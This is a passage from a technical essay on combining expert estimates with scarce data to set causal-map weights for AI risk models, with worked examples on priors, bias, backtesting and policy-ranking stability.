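The modeller must also choose the prior's width. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) describes a proposal by Sullivan and Greenland to set the width from a plausible range for an odds ratio, the factor by which a cause multiplies the odds of an outcome. A 95% range from 0.25 to 4 corresponds to a prior variance of 1/2. An FCM weight is the logarithm of a similar ratio when f is logistic with c = 1. The experts' 0.5 ± 0.2 therefore means that moving deployment from the bottom to the top of its scale multiplies x/(1 − x) for incidents by between 1.1 and 2.4. The experts can judge whether that range looks right.

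Another option is to tune the prior's width on the data. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, repeatedly prompted language models for regression coefficients and used the answers as shrinkage targets. They set the prior's overall strength by cross-validation because earlier research had found that language models often get the direction of an effect right but are poorly calibrated. The targets improved predictions on four of five datasets, but the differences between candidate priors in cross-validation were smaller than the noise, so the procedure was better at avoiding a bad prior than at finding the best one. Eight yearly observations would probably be too few even to avoid a bad prior reliably.

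A prior also makes updating simple, because the current estimate can be the target for the next batch of data. In van Wieringen and Binder's simplest case, with λ = 1, each new batch halves the average error left over from the starting value. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI risk models need this kind of regular updating as evaluations, incidents and red-team results arrive. But van Wieringen and Binder assume the true effects stay constant. If a new generation of AI may have changed an effect, the modeller should widen the prior before adding the new data.

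### Expert pseudo-counts

For a Bayesian network, the counterpart is to express the expert's judgement as imaginary cases, or pseudo-counts. In an earlier example, 10 of 25 countries with high capability and tight restrictions had high deployment. Suppose an expert had put the probability at 70% and the modeller treats that opinion as worth ten cases, seven with high deployment and three without. The combined estimate is

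(7 + 10)/(10 + 25) = 49%

The ten cases correspond to a Beta distribution with α = 7 and β = 3, which has a standard deviation of 0.14. An expert's estimate of 70% with a standard deviation of 0.07 is equivalent to about 42 cases. With more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta distribution and needs one pseudo-count for each outcome.

If a combination of capability and restrictions never occurs in the records, the estimate stays at the expert's value. The finished table doesn't show whether a number comes from 200 countries or from none, so a modeller should publish the real and imaginary counts side by side.

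### How wrong can the experts be?

Let b be the experts' error, v the variance of an unbiased fitted weight, and a the experts' share in the average. The combined weight misses the truth by ab plus (1 − a) times the random error in the data. That random error averages zero, so the expected squared error is

a²b² + (1 − a)²v

The experts alone have a squared error of b², and the data alone have an expected squared error of v. So the mix beats the data when b² is below v(2 − a)/a, and beats the experts when b² is above v(1 − a)/(1 + a). In the D→I example, a is 0.8 and v is 0.16, so the mix beats both sources if the experts' error is between about 0.13 and 0.49. The table gives the square root of the expected squared error, which is a typical size for the error.

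| Experts' error | Experts alone | Data alone | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Adding the data reduces accuracy very little when the experts are nearly right, but if they are off by 0.6, the modeller would have done better to use the data alone. For any value of a, the combined estimate is at least as accurate as the less accurate of its two sources.

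The best share for the experts is v/(v + b²), which makes the mix more accurate than either source unless the experts are exactly right. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) likewise finds that a wrong target can still reduce squared error if the strength of the penalty is well chosen, and that closer targets help more. In practice nobody knows b, so the modeller uses the experts' stated standard deviation, which gives overconfident experts too large a share. If they state 0.2 but their typical error is 0.5, they get a share of 80% when it should be 39%. This is a serious concern because about three quarters of the experts in Cooke's studies failed a conventional calibration test.

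Fitted weights are often biased too, for the reasons given earlier. If the data have a bias of c, the expected squared error of the mix becomes

(ab + (1 − a)c)² + (1 − a)²v

The error of the mix now depends on whether the two biases have the same sign. With b = 0.2, the typical error is 0.18 if the data are unbiased, 0.14 if c is −0.2, and 0.22 if c is 0.2, which is slightly worse than using the experts alone. Expert and data-based estimates probably often err in the same direction, for example when a shared trend is mistaken for a causal effect in both.

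A larger dataset can make the problem worse, because v shrinks while c doesn't. In the earlier example of feedback between deployment and restrictions, a large sample gave a coefficient of +0.67 when the true effect was −0.5. Suppose this estimate has a standard error of 0.05 and experts say −0.4 ± 0.2 on the same scale. The combined estimate is +0.61, which has the wrong sign and a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the modeller allows for bias in the data, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is −0.25 ± 0.19.

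Someone has to judge how large that allowance should be, and cross-validation can't replace that judgement. As Langseth and colleagues point out for predictions about a new population, the test data come from the same source as the data used for fitting, so they contain the same bias.

### Signs, orderings and ranges

Experts who can't put a number on an influence may still be confident about its sign, the range its strength falls in, or which of two influences is stronger. The modeller can use these judgements as constraints when fitting the model to the data.

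The effect of an expert constraint depends on the fitting method. Suppose experts say only that the weight of D→I is positive, and the estimate from data is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.4. Least squares still gives 0.1, because that value is already positive. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely gives an average of 0.34 ± 0.24, because it excludes the negative values that the data alone would allow. If the standard error were 0.1, the average would be 0.13, so the constraint would matter much less.

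If the best fit breaks a constraint on a weight, least squares usually puts that weight exactly on the limit. In an earlier example, a single observation showed only that the weights of capability and restrictions on deployment added up to 0.1, and the pseudoinverse set each to 0.05. Requiring the weight on R→D to be zero or negative changes the solution to 0.1 for capability and 0 for restrictions, which removes the wrong sign but also removes the arrow from restrictions to deployment.

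Zhou, Fenton and Neil (2014), in *Bayesian network approach to multinomial parameter learning using data and expert judgments*, tested their method on a network for predicting software defects. The network has eight nodes with three states each and 80 independent probabilities. Software experts gave ten judgements as constraints, such as that defects have a more than 80% chance of being low when design quality is high and the component is simple. With these judgements and 20 cases, the method was as accurate as plain counting with 320 cases or counting from a uniform prior with 230. Zhou and colleagues generated the cases from an existing network and took its probabilities as the truth, so the test doesn't show how accurate the method is when experts are wrong about the real world.

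One of Zhou and colleagues' smaller examples shows how strong a constraint can be. In ten observations, outcome A occurs four times and outcome B six times, but an expert says that A is more likely. The method puts the probability of A at 55%, close to the true value of 58% set for the example. But with 400 cases of A and 600 of B, the estimate would still have to be above 50%, even though data like these would have less than a one in a billion chance of occurring if the expert were right. A constraint is a prior that gives zero probability to values outside its limits, so no amount of data can move the estimate past them. Zhou and colleagues note that their method doesn't account for differences in how trustworthy the experts or the data are.

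### Fixed weights and a tuned curve

Nápoles, Vanhoenshoven and Vanhoof (2018), in *Short-term Cognitive Networks, Flexible Reasoning and Nonsynaptic Learning*, leave the weights as they are and fit the function f instead. They call this nonsynaptic learning because the weights resemble the synapses between brain cells. Each concept gets its own curve

f(z) = 1/(1 + q·e^(−c(z − h)))^(1/r)

where z is the weighted sum of the incoming influences. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, sets the steepness c, the offset h and the shape parameters q and r.

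Tuning c leaves the stated weights unchanged but rescales the effect of all of a concept's incoming weights together. The method therefore preserves only the signs of the weights and the ratios between those on the arrows into each concept. The experts decide that capability affects deployment 1.2 times as strongly as restrictions do, and tuning c to the data sets how strong both influences are.

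This approach suits relative comparisons, which supply ratios but no overall scale. It also suits short histories, because if q and r stay at 1, each concept needs only two fitted numbers, however many causes it has. But the data can't correct a wrong ratio, and because c has to be positive, they can't correct a wrong sign either.

Nápoles and colleagues tested the method on 35 small datasets, predicting each numerical variable from the others. Its average error was lower than that of linear regression, random forests and three other standard methods, all run with default settings, but the difference from the next-best method was not significant at the 5% level. In a second test, which involved filling in corrupted values, it also outperformed an FCM whose weights came from a genetic algorithm.

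These results are weak evidence about expert knowledge, because no experts took part. Nápoles and colleagues calculated the "given" weights from the same kind of data by regressing each pair of variables. They warn against expecting good predictions from poorly defined weights. Their network also discards most of what has built up at each step and returns to the starting values, and they acknowledge that it therefore can't capture how a system changes over time. That is a major drawback for a map meant to show feedback. A modeller could still tune the curves of an ordinary FCM, but the 35 tests don't show how well that would work.

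### Averaging the outputs of separate maps

A modeller can run an expert map and a fitted map separately and average their predictions instead of combining their weights. The maps can use different concepts, or even be different types of model, as long as they predict the same quantity.

In an earlier example, two versions of the five-concept map fitted the same resting values, but full restrictions lowered deployment by 0.12 in one and had no effect in the other. Averaging their predictions gives a fall of 0.06. For two predictions, the squared error of the average equals the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. If the true fall is 0.10, the two maps are off by 0.02 and 0.10, and the average is off by 0.04. Averaging therefore has a lower expected squared error than choosing one of the maps at random, but here it is less accurate than the better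 map.

Averaging two maps can also give a prediction that neither map makes. If both maps predict cycles between high and low deployment but in opposite phases, their average is a steady middling level. Giving more weight to the map with the better forecasting record doesn't necessarily help with policy questions, since a fitted map can forecast well and still be wrong about the effects of interventions. For a choice between policies, reporting how each map ranks them is usually more useful. Langseth and colleagues similarly note that when an ensemble averages many fitted models, disagreement between the models shows how uncertain a prediction is, but not how to improve it.

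### Concepts that nobody has measured

None of these methods can make up for missing evidence. For an arrow from commercial pressure to safety culture, with no measurements of either, the data have a precision of zero and the combined weight equals the prior. van Wieringen and Binder prove a general version of this result. If some combination of causes never varies in any dataset, the estimate can keep its original error in that combination no matter how many datasets are added. This can happen when two causes always change in proportion to each other, even if both are measured perfectly.

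Gaps in the records are a smaller problem. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) explains that a network can handle missing entries because it contains the dependencies among all the variables. If someone surveyed safety culture in three years out of eight, the modeller can learn from those years how it relates to the other variables and use those relations to estimate the missing values.

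Data on neighbouring concepts can help estimate the weights of arrows to and from a concept that has not been measured. Suppose a modeller has good data on commercial pressure and on incidents, but none on safety culture, which lies between them. Experts give the arrow from pressure to culture a weight of −0.5 and the arrow from culture to incidents −0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the links are roughly linear and there is no other path, pressure should raise incidents by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If precise data show an effect of 0.1, at least one of the weights must be too strong. The most plausible pair is then about −0.41 and −0.24, but −0.25 and −0.40 would fit the data equally well. The data constrain only the product of the two weights, so the division between them still depends on the experts' estimates.

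A proxy for an unobserved variable should have its own node. *Predicting Latent Variables with Knowledge and Data*, which describes a network for a dangerous blood-clotting disorder in injured patients, warns that people often confuse an unobserved variable with its measurements. In a map of AI risk, an arrow could run from safety culture to the number of safety tests a company publishes. That number would be evidence about the culture, and the map could allow for companies that publish many tests for publicity.

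### Adding an unobserved cause to a fitted network

Sometimes a modeller has good data on an outcome but wants to add a cause that the data don't cover. Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2016), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Data in Bayesian Networks*, point out that the cause has already influenced the recorded outcomes, so adding its effect would count it twice. They therefore require the network to give the same average outcome as before whenever the new cause is unknown.

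In their example, data show average yearly returns of 6% on property, 3% on bonds and 10% on shares. An investor called Peter wants to add economic growth, which he remembers being negative in two of the past ten years. He judges that shares return −15% when growth is negative. The average return on shares when growth is positive must then be

(10 − 0.2 × (−15))/0.8 = 16.25%

In general, with m possible states of the new cause, the expert gives the average outcome for all but one of them and the formula supplies the last:

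rₘ = (r − Σ pⱼrⱼ)/pₘ

Here r is the average in the data, pⱼ is the probability of state j, rⱼ is the expert's estimate of the average outcome in that state, and the sum runs over the other m − 1 states. If the new cause depends on a measured one, the modeller repeats the calculation for each state of the measured cause, using different probabilities each time.

The same reasoning applies to fitted weights in an FCM. In an earlier example, a regression that left out safety measures gave D→I a weight of 0.26, because each unit of deployment brought 0.4 units of safety measures, which have a weight of −0.6 on I. If experts supply the 0.4 and the −0.6, the modeller has to raise the direct weight to 0.26 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.50 so that the total effect still matches the data.

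Constantinou and colleagues preserve averages but not variances. In their example, share returns have a variance of 500 in the original model, and they keep that variance within each of the two states of the economy. The difference in average returns between the states adds 156, which raises the overall variance to 656. They argue that there is no reason to preserve the variance fully. But if the original data covered good and bad years, the 500 already included the swings in the economy. A variance of 344 within each state would bring the total back to 500.

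The variance can also show that a judgement is impossible. If Peter had said −60% instead of −15%, the difference between the two states alone would imply a variance of 1,225, more than twice the variance in the data. Constantinou and colleagues test whether a judgement is realistic by measuring how far the distribution in each state lies from the original one, and recommend going back to the expert when the distance is too large. For a yes/no outcome, the formula can give an impossible probability. Suppose 10% of AI companies have a serious incident each year, and an expert says that half of all companies have a weak safety culture and that 30% of those have an incident. The rate for the other half would then have to be −10%.

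Events that have never happened need different treatment, because historical data can't include their effects. Peter fears that Greece will leave the euro, so he uses historical averages for what happens if it stays and his own estimates for what happens if it leaves. His expected return falls from 6.6% to −0.48%, which implies that he put the probability of an exit at 30%. A map could include a first AI catastrophe in the same way, with experts estimating both its probability and its effects.

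The method assumes that the data are rich and accurate enough for their averages to be worth preserving. It also doesn't apply when the new concept lies between two measured ones, as safety culture does in the chain above, because the data then describe the whole path instead of a single arrow.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The precision formula assumes that the experts and the data provide independent evidence, but many AI experts have studied the same public charts and benchmarks that a modeller would use to fit the model.

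Suppose the experts first estimated 0.5 ± 0.2, saw a study that gave 0.1 ± 0.1, and sensibly revised their estimate to 0.18 ± 0.09. If the modeller uses this revised estimate as a prior and adds the same study again, the result is 0.14 ± 0.07, which is lower and less uncertain even though there is no new evidence.

A modeller who knows exactly what the experts saw can avoid counting the same evidence twice by subtracting the study's precision from the experts'. Usually nobody knows, because experts absorb evidence from many sources over years. It is safer to use only data that appeared after the elicitation, or to ask experts about mechanisms and experience that the dataset doesn't cover. The problem is harder when language models provide the judgements, since their training data may include papers about the dataset.

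### When experts and data conflict

The precision formula gives the same combined uncertainty whether the two sources agree or contradict each other. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, for example, the developers expected AI to change their working time by −24%, but the measured change was +19%, with an interval that corresponds to a standard error of about 9 points. If a modeller had treated the developers' forecast as accurate to within ±5 points, the formula would have given −15% ± 4, a confident prediction of a time saving even though the trial found a slowdown.

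We can check whether two sources are consistent by dividing the gap between them by its expected size, √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. For the trial, this gives 43/10.7, or about 4, which would almost never happen if both uncertainties were right. The two sources on D→I, 0.5 ± 0.2 and 0.1 ± 0.4, give 0.9, which is within the normal range.

A modeller can allow for conflict between the forecast and the data by adding a second, much wider part to the prior. Suppose the narrow part, −24% ± 5, gets 90% of the probability and the wide part, 0% ± 40, gets 10%. The trial result is so unlikely under the narrow part that almost all the probability shifts to the wide one, and the combined estimate is about +18% ± 10. If the trial had found −20%, the narrow part would have kept nearly all the probability, and the estimate would have stayed close to the forecast.

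With this calculation, strong data can outweigh a confident expert's estimate, but it assumes that the data measure the right thing. If the arrow represents AI's effect on programmers in general, the modeller should also widen the standard error of such a small and specific trial, again using judgement to decide by how much.

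## Does combining them make a map more reliable?

Psychologists compared experts, data and combinations of the two long before anyone mapped AI risk. They typically tested how well each could predict an outcome, such as a student's grades, from a few measured factors. The weights on those factors correspond to the weights on the arrows into a single concept in a causal map.

### Equal weights against regression

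In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared human predictions with four kinds of formula. The first imitates a judge, using weights from a regression of the judge's predictions on the factors. The second uses random weights whose signs the researchers fixed in advance. The third puts all the factors on a common scale and weights them equally. The fourth is a regression on the real outcomes, scored on cases not used to set its weights. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcome.

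| Outcome | Cases | Factors | Judges | Imitated judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 90 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

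The judges came last in every row, although the 0.19 for faculty ratings is based on only 23 of the students. Regression beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where it had 78 cases per factor. Dawes cites simulations suggesting that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per factor to beat equal weights.

The judges' own weights added little. Formulas that imitated the judges did slightly better than random weights in the first row and worse in the other three. The experts were more useful for choosing the factors and their signs. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors described features of biopsies from 193 patients and rated the severity of each case. Their ratings barely correlated with survival time, but a regression on the features they described predicted it.

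This is some evidence against spending much effort eliciting exact weights. It isn't decisive, because the judges in these studies made overall predictions and researchers inferred the weights afterwards. Experts might do better when asked directly how strong an influence is.

### How many cases regression needs

Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, later recommended a much higher threshold for using regression. They drew samples from large real and synthetic datasets, calculated several kinds of weights from each sample, and tested the weights on the full dataset. A reading group's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018) quotes their advice to avoid regression unless the errors are extremely small or there are more than 100 cases per factor.

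The notes explain the result as a trade-off. Equal weights are biased but don't change between samples, while regression weights are unbiased but vary a lot when data are scarce. The notes also criticise equal weights for barely using the data, which at most determine the signs of the weights, and in practice experts chose the signs too.

*Simpler Isn't Better* (Nelson, 2018) repeated part of the study with parameters in a range that seemed plausible for the social sciences, and equal weights performed quite differently. It advises researchers to keep using ordinary regression except in the rare case where they have strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters are related.

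The threshold is disputed, but with seven yearly transitions and three causes, a map of AI has only about two cases per cause, far below even the lower threshold. A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, also called *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, suggests a compromise that its author had not tried. Each weight is a common strength multiplied by its own factor, which has a prior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of, say, 0.2. The data then mainly determine the common strength, and a weight departs from the others only if there is strong evidence that it should. For a short AI series, experts could supply the signs of the weights.

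### Wrong weights matter more for policies than for forecasts

Equal weights do well because many sets of weights give nearly the same predictions. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation between the two sums rises to 0.99. Wainer (1976) proved in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that under very general circumstances equal weights lose almost no accuracy on the original data.

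The weights still matter for a policy that changes only X, because its effect is twice as large under 2X + Y as under X + 2Y. Equal weights also imply that every cause of a concept is equally strong, so they can't show which cause a government should target first.

The studies also scored predictions by correlation, which doesn't change when all the weights double. In an FCM, doubling the weights strengthens every feedback loop and can change the state the map settles into. So these results support using rough weights to forecast a single concept, but they are much weaker evidence for using them in a map with feedback.

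Some policy rankings stay the same even with rough weights. If every arrow in the five-concept map has a strength of 0.5 and keeps its original sign, full restrictions bring incidents to 0.556 and zero spending brings them to 0.561. Restrictions do slightly better, as they did with the original weights.

### Averaging a model with managers' forecasts

Combining the two sources can beat using either alone when each has information the other lacks. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting situations and found that a combination of a statistical model and managers' judgement always beat either one alone. In cross-validated tests, the share of variation explained by the combination was on average 0.09, or 16%, higher than that explained by the better of the two. They also assessed a simple rule that weights the model and the manager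 equally.

That rule had mixed results in a larger test by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*. They collected about 66,000 sales forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Software produced each forecast, and managers adjusted about a fifth of them, for example because they expected a promotion to raise sales. The table gives average percentage errors on later forecasts held back for testing. The "fitted correction" is a regression that uses earlier forecasts to estimate how much weight to give the managers' adjustments.

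| Forecasts | Number | Software alone | After adjustment | Average of the two | Fitted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, adjusted up | 639 | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, adjusted down | 720 | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, adjusted up | 627 | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, adjusted down | 612 | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

In every row, the average was worse than the better of its two inputs. By median error, which extreme cases affect less, the average beat both inputs for the manufacturers but fell between them for the retailer. The managers had already seen the software's forecast, so averaging the two only halved their adjustments. This was a harder test of Blattberg and Hoch's rule, which was meant for independent forecasts.

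Judgement clearly did harm in the upward adjustments. Managers were too optimistic, and about half of the retailer's upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. Averaging removed only part of the harm. The fitted correction did better because it estimated the managers' bias, but that required a long record of their past adjustments and the results. Nobody has such a record for experts who rate the arrows on a map of AI risk.

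Averaging a model's forecast with an expert's can improve accuracy even when the expert is biased. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* treats an expert's forecast as an implicit equation, like the formulas that imitate judges, plus intuition that the equation doesn't explain. It argues that averaging helps when the equation accounts for most of the expert's forecast, and data from 1,221 sales cases support this.

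Tests on causal maps themselves are less informative. Zhou and colleagues took their "true" probabilities from an existing network, and Nápoles and colleagues' tests involved no experts. A convincing test would run the same map with expert weights, fitted weights and combined weights, and compare each version's predictions with new measurements of a real system.

### Priors from language models

If human experts are scarce, a modeller can ask a language model for the priors. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked one for a best guess and a standard deviation for every coefficient of a linear model. They repeated the request with 100 wordings of the task and mixed the resulting normal distributions into one prior. They then updated this prior with real data and compared the results with those from an uninformative prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.

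The most useful test used private data, which the language models can't have seen in training, to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. The dataset had 10 features and 371 labelled days from 78 people. Priors from all three language models gave higher accuracy than the uninformative prior at every sample size tested. The model with a language-model prior needed only about 15 labelled days to match the best accuracy of the model with the uninformative prior, and it reached that accuracy 220 days earlier in the study.

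The gains varied in other tests. For heart disease, GPT-3.5's priors were mostly close to the uninformative one and gave no improvement, while two other models gave considerably better priors. On a synthetic task, the errors were about a tenth as large after five examples, but the prompt contained the exact equation, and the advantage disappeared after 20 examples.

Capstick and colleagues also found that the coefficients GPT-3.5 gave when asked for a prior differed from those it used when it made predictions directly. They suspect that the stated priors make better use of the model's knowledge. The difference means that a language model's answer about an arrow in a causal map may depend on how the modeller asks.

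The main comparison uses a weak baseline. An analyst with little data would usually tune a regularisation penalty or start with equal weights and sensible signs, and either might have closed some of the gap. It would help to know how much of the improvement came from the signs alone.

There is less evidence about whether combining them can make a map less reliable. Langseth and colleagues' shrinkage targets failed to help on one of five datasets. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Selby and colleagues, which found that language models can give informative priors but are biased towards well-represented contexts and inconsistent with each other. New AI risks are poorly represented in any training data, so this bias could be worse for them than for common diseases.

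### What carries over to AI

The algebra behind borrowing expert knowledge when data are scarce applies in any field, but the size of the benefit in other fields doesn't carry over to AI risk. The students received grades, laboratories confirmed the infections, and companies counted their sales, so researchers could see which weights worked. The researchers also had hundreds or thousands of cases. For most arrows in a map of AI risk, there are few outcomes or none.

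The relations in the earlier studies were probably also more stable. But Fildes and colleagues suggest that even in sales forecasting, relations often change too quickly for corrections to work on later data. METR's two trials of coding tools suggest that the effects of AI may change even faster, so a prior can be out of date by the time someone has collected enough data to improve it.

Equal weights also work only if the signs are correct. The psychologists could safely assume that good test scores go with good grades, but experts on AI can get even the sign wrong, as the forecasters in METR's first trial did.

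Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They expect that combining experiments, historical records and expert judgement will be desirable, but they consider it an open problem how to select and weigh these sources. They also note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate on. Better measurements could therefore improve both the data and the expert estimates behind a combined weight, but would also make the two less independent.

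### Backtesting the three sets of weights

A modeller can compare expert, fitted and combined weights on one AI map with a rolling backtest. With yearly data from 2019 to 2026, the modeller freezes all three versions of the map at the end of 2022 and uses each to forecast the measured concepts in 2023. The modeller then records the errors, adds the 2023 data, refits the weights and forecasts 2024. Repeating this up to 2026 gives four forecasts of each concept per version.

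The test should include two simpler alternatives, the map with equal weights and a forecast that the latest trend will continue. If the trend forecast is more accurate, the map's arrows have not improved prediction, though the map may still be useful for comparing policies.

Information from later years can easily leak into such a test. An expert who rates an arrow in 2026 already knows what happened in 2023, and a language model's training data may include it. The modeller also has to fix the 0-to-1 scales in advance and use the figures that were available at the time, not later revisions. A cleaner test would be to publish the three maps now and score them in 2027.

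Four years of forecasts can't show which map is better unless the differences are huge. Even if two sets of weights are equally good, there is a one in eight chance that one or the other wins all four years. If the better set would win 70% of the time, detecting this reliably from a simple count of wins would take roughly 50 years. Quarterly data and separate series for several companies or countries help, but those forecasts aren't fully independent because they are affected by the same shocks.

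The same forecasts provide a rough check of calibration. Three measured concepts over four years give 12 forecasts, so about one true value should fall outside the 90% intervals. If the intervals were right and the errors independent, the chance of four or more falling outside would be less than 3%.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised further problems with historical data. Sources disagree widely about how much damage an incident caused, and records often omit whether AI contributed. As criminals adopt AI in less obvious ways, data on attacks without AI will become harder to find. Analysts may then need trials with recruited participants to estimate how much AI helps attackers.

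### Redrawing the weights

A backtest measures forecast accuracy, but a government may care more about which policy ranks first. In a perturbation test, the modeller draws each edge weight from its distribution, runs the map under each policy, records the ranking, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which a policy comes first shows how much the ranking depends on the exact weights.

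In the five-concept map, full restrictions lower incidents more than zero spending does if the weight on R→D is more negative than about −0.136. Suppose experts put that weight at −0.5 ± 0.2 and a regression estimates it at −0.1 ± 0.4. The table keeps the other weights fixed and assumes normal errors.

| Source of the R→D weight | Weight | Restrictions rank first |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.50 ± 0.20 | 97% |
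| Regression | −0.10 ± 0.40 | 46% |
| Combined by precision | −0.42 ± 0.18 | 94% |
| Experts with a wider range | −0.50 ± 0.50 | 77% |

Combining the two sources makes the ranking far more stable than the regression alone does, but slightly less stable than the experts alone do, because the data move the weight closer to the point where the ranking changes. This lower stability is no reason to leave out the data, because a stable ranking can be wrong, and experts can always make theirs look stable by giving narrow ranges. If their typical error is really 0.5, their 97% should be 77%.

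The draws also have to preserve correlations between the weights. In the earlier example of computing power and research spending, each weight had a standard error of 0.47, but their sum had a standard error of only 0.1. If the modeller drew the two weights independently, the standard error of their sum would be about 0.66, more than six times the correct value. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models assume independent parameters, although AI capabilities tend to improve together. They see the number of possible correlations as a good reason to keep models small, since even ten parameters have 45 pairs that could be correlated.

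### Which arrows deserve an experiment

An arrow is worth measuring if its weight is uncertain and a plausible value would change the decision. The weight on D→I doesn't meet the second condition for the choice above, because both policies affect incidents only through deployment. As long as the weight is positive, its exact size can't change which policy lowers incidents more. The size would matter if the government were deciding whether the reduction justifies the cost.

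The weight on R→D can change the choice. Suppose the loss from choosing the worse policy grows in proportion to the distance between the true weight and the tipping point of −0.136. If the current estimate is m away from the tipping point and has a standard deviation of s, the expected benefit of learning the exact weight is

s · [φ(m/s) − (m/s)(1 − Φ(m/s))]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of its area to the left. This gives 0.142 for the regression estimate and 0.004 for the combined one, so learning the weight is worth about 33 times as much to someone who has only the regression. For the experts, it gives 0.003 with their stated range and 0.068 with the wider one. Overconfident experts therefore do more than distort the weights. They can also make an important experiment look like a waste of money.

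Real experiments only estimate the weight. If a modeller starts from the combined estimate, a second study with the same standard error as the first, 0.4, would change the choice only if it found a weight above about +1.3, which is outside the range an FCM allows. A study with a standard error of 0.1 would change the choice if it found any weight above −0.05. Before paying for a study, a modeller can calculate which results would change the decision and how likely they are.

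Researchers may not be able to test the arrows that matter most, such as R→D, in a trial. For arrows they can test, Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results of uplift trials with the model's estimates before adding those results to the model. Once the results are in the model, comparing them with its estimates no longer tests the model.

### When different maps agree on the ranking

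Modellers can also check whether maps built in different ways support the same policies. Participants in the workshop expected the field to need several models. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models may matter more for decisions than exact accuracy. Two models could give very different figures for annual damage and still rank interventions in the same order.

Agreement between maps on how to rank policies is stronger evidence when the maps are more independent. Three policies can be ranked in six ways, so two maps with random rankings would agree one time in six. Maps that use the same experts, benchmarks and incident records would agree far more often, even if they were wrong. Comparing an expert map with a fitted map that uses separate evidence is a better test than comparing two versions of the same map.

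Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging models, as weather forecasters do when they give more weight to models with better records. In weather forecasting, this produces calibrated probabilities and narrower intervals than the raw collection of models. But weather forecasters find out every day how well each model did. Without outcomes, the modeller still has to rely on judgement to weight the models.

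Workshop participants proposed measures of internal quality for models that can't be checked against outcomes. One is sensitivity analysis, which varies an input and records how much the output changes. Another uses Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs according to each input's average contribution over every order of adding them. If the inputs rank in the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least consistent. Jackson and colleagues say this consistency doesn't show that the model represents the real risk accurately.

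### Catastrophes that have not happened

None of these tests can check a map's probability of an AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. Years without one provide very little evidence. Suppose one map puts the annual chance at 1% and another at 0.1%. Eight years without a catastrophe have a probability of 92% under the first map and 99% under the second, so someone who started with equal confidence in both would now favour the second by only 52% to 48%. Favouring it by 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without a catastrophe, assuming the annual risk stayed constant.

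Near misses could provide more evidence, but Jackson and colleagues report that they are poorly documented. Trials can test some steps that lead to a catastrophe, such as whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Even if a map got every tested step right, its overall estimate could be wrong because the steps depend on one another, or because an extreme event follows a path the map leaves out. A perturbation test covers only the arrows and distributions the modeller included.

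This limits some uses of a map more than others. Jackson and colleagues think rough or directional estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to fund first. Setting a limit on acceptable risk may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. But workshop participants noted that many current methods cover only some possible scenarios and so may give lower bounds, and better edge weights can't correct for the scenarios a map omits.
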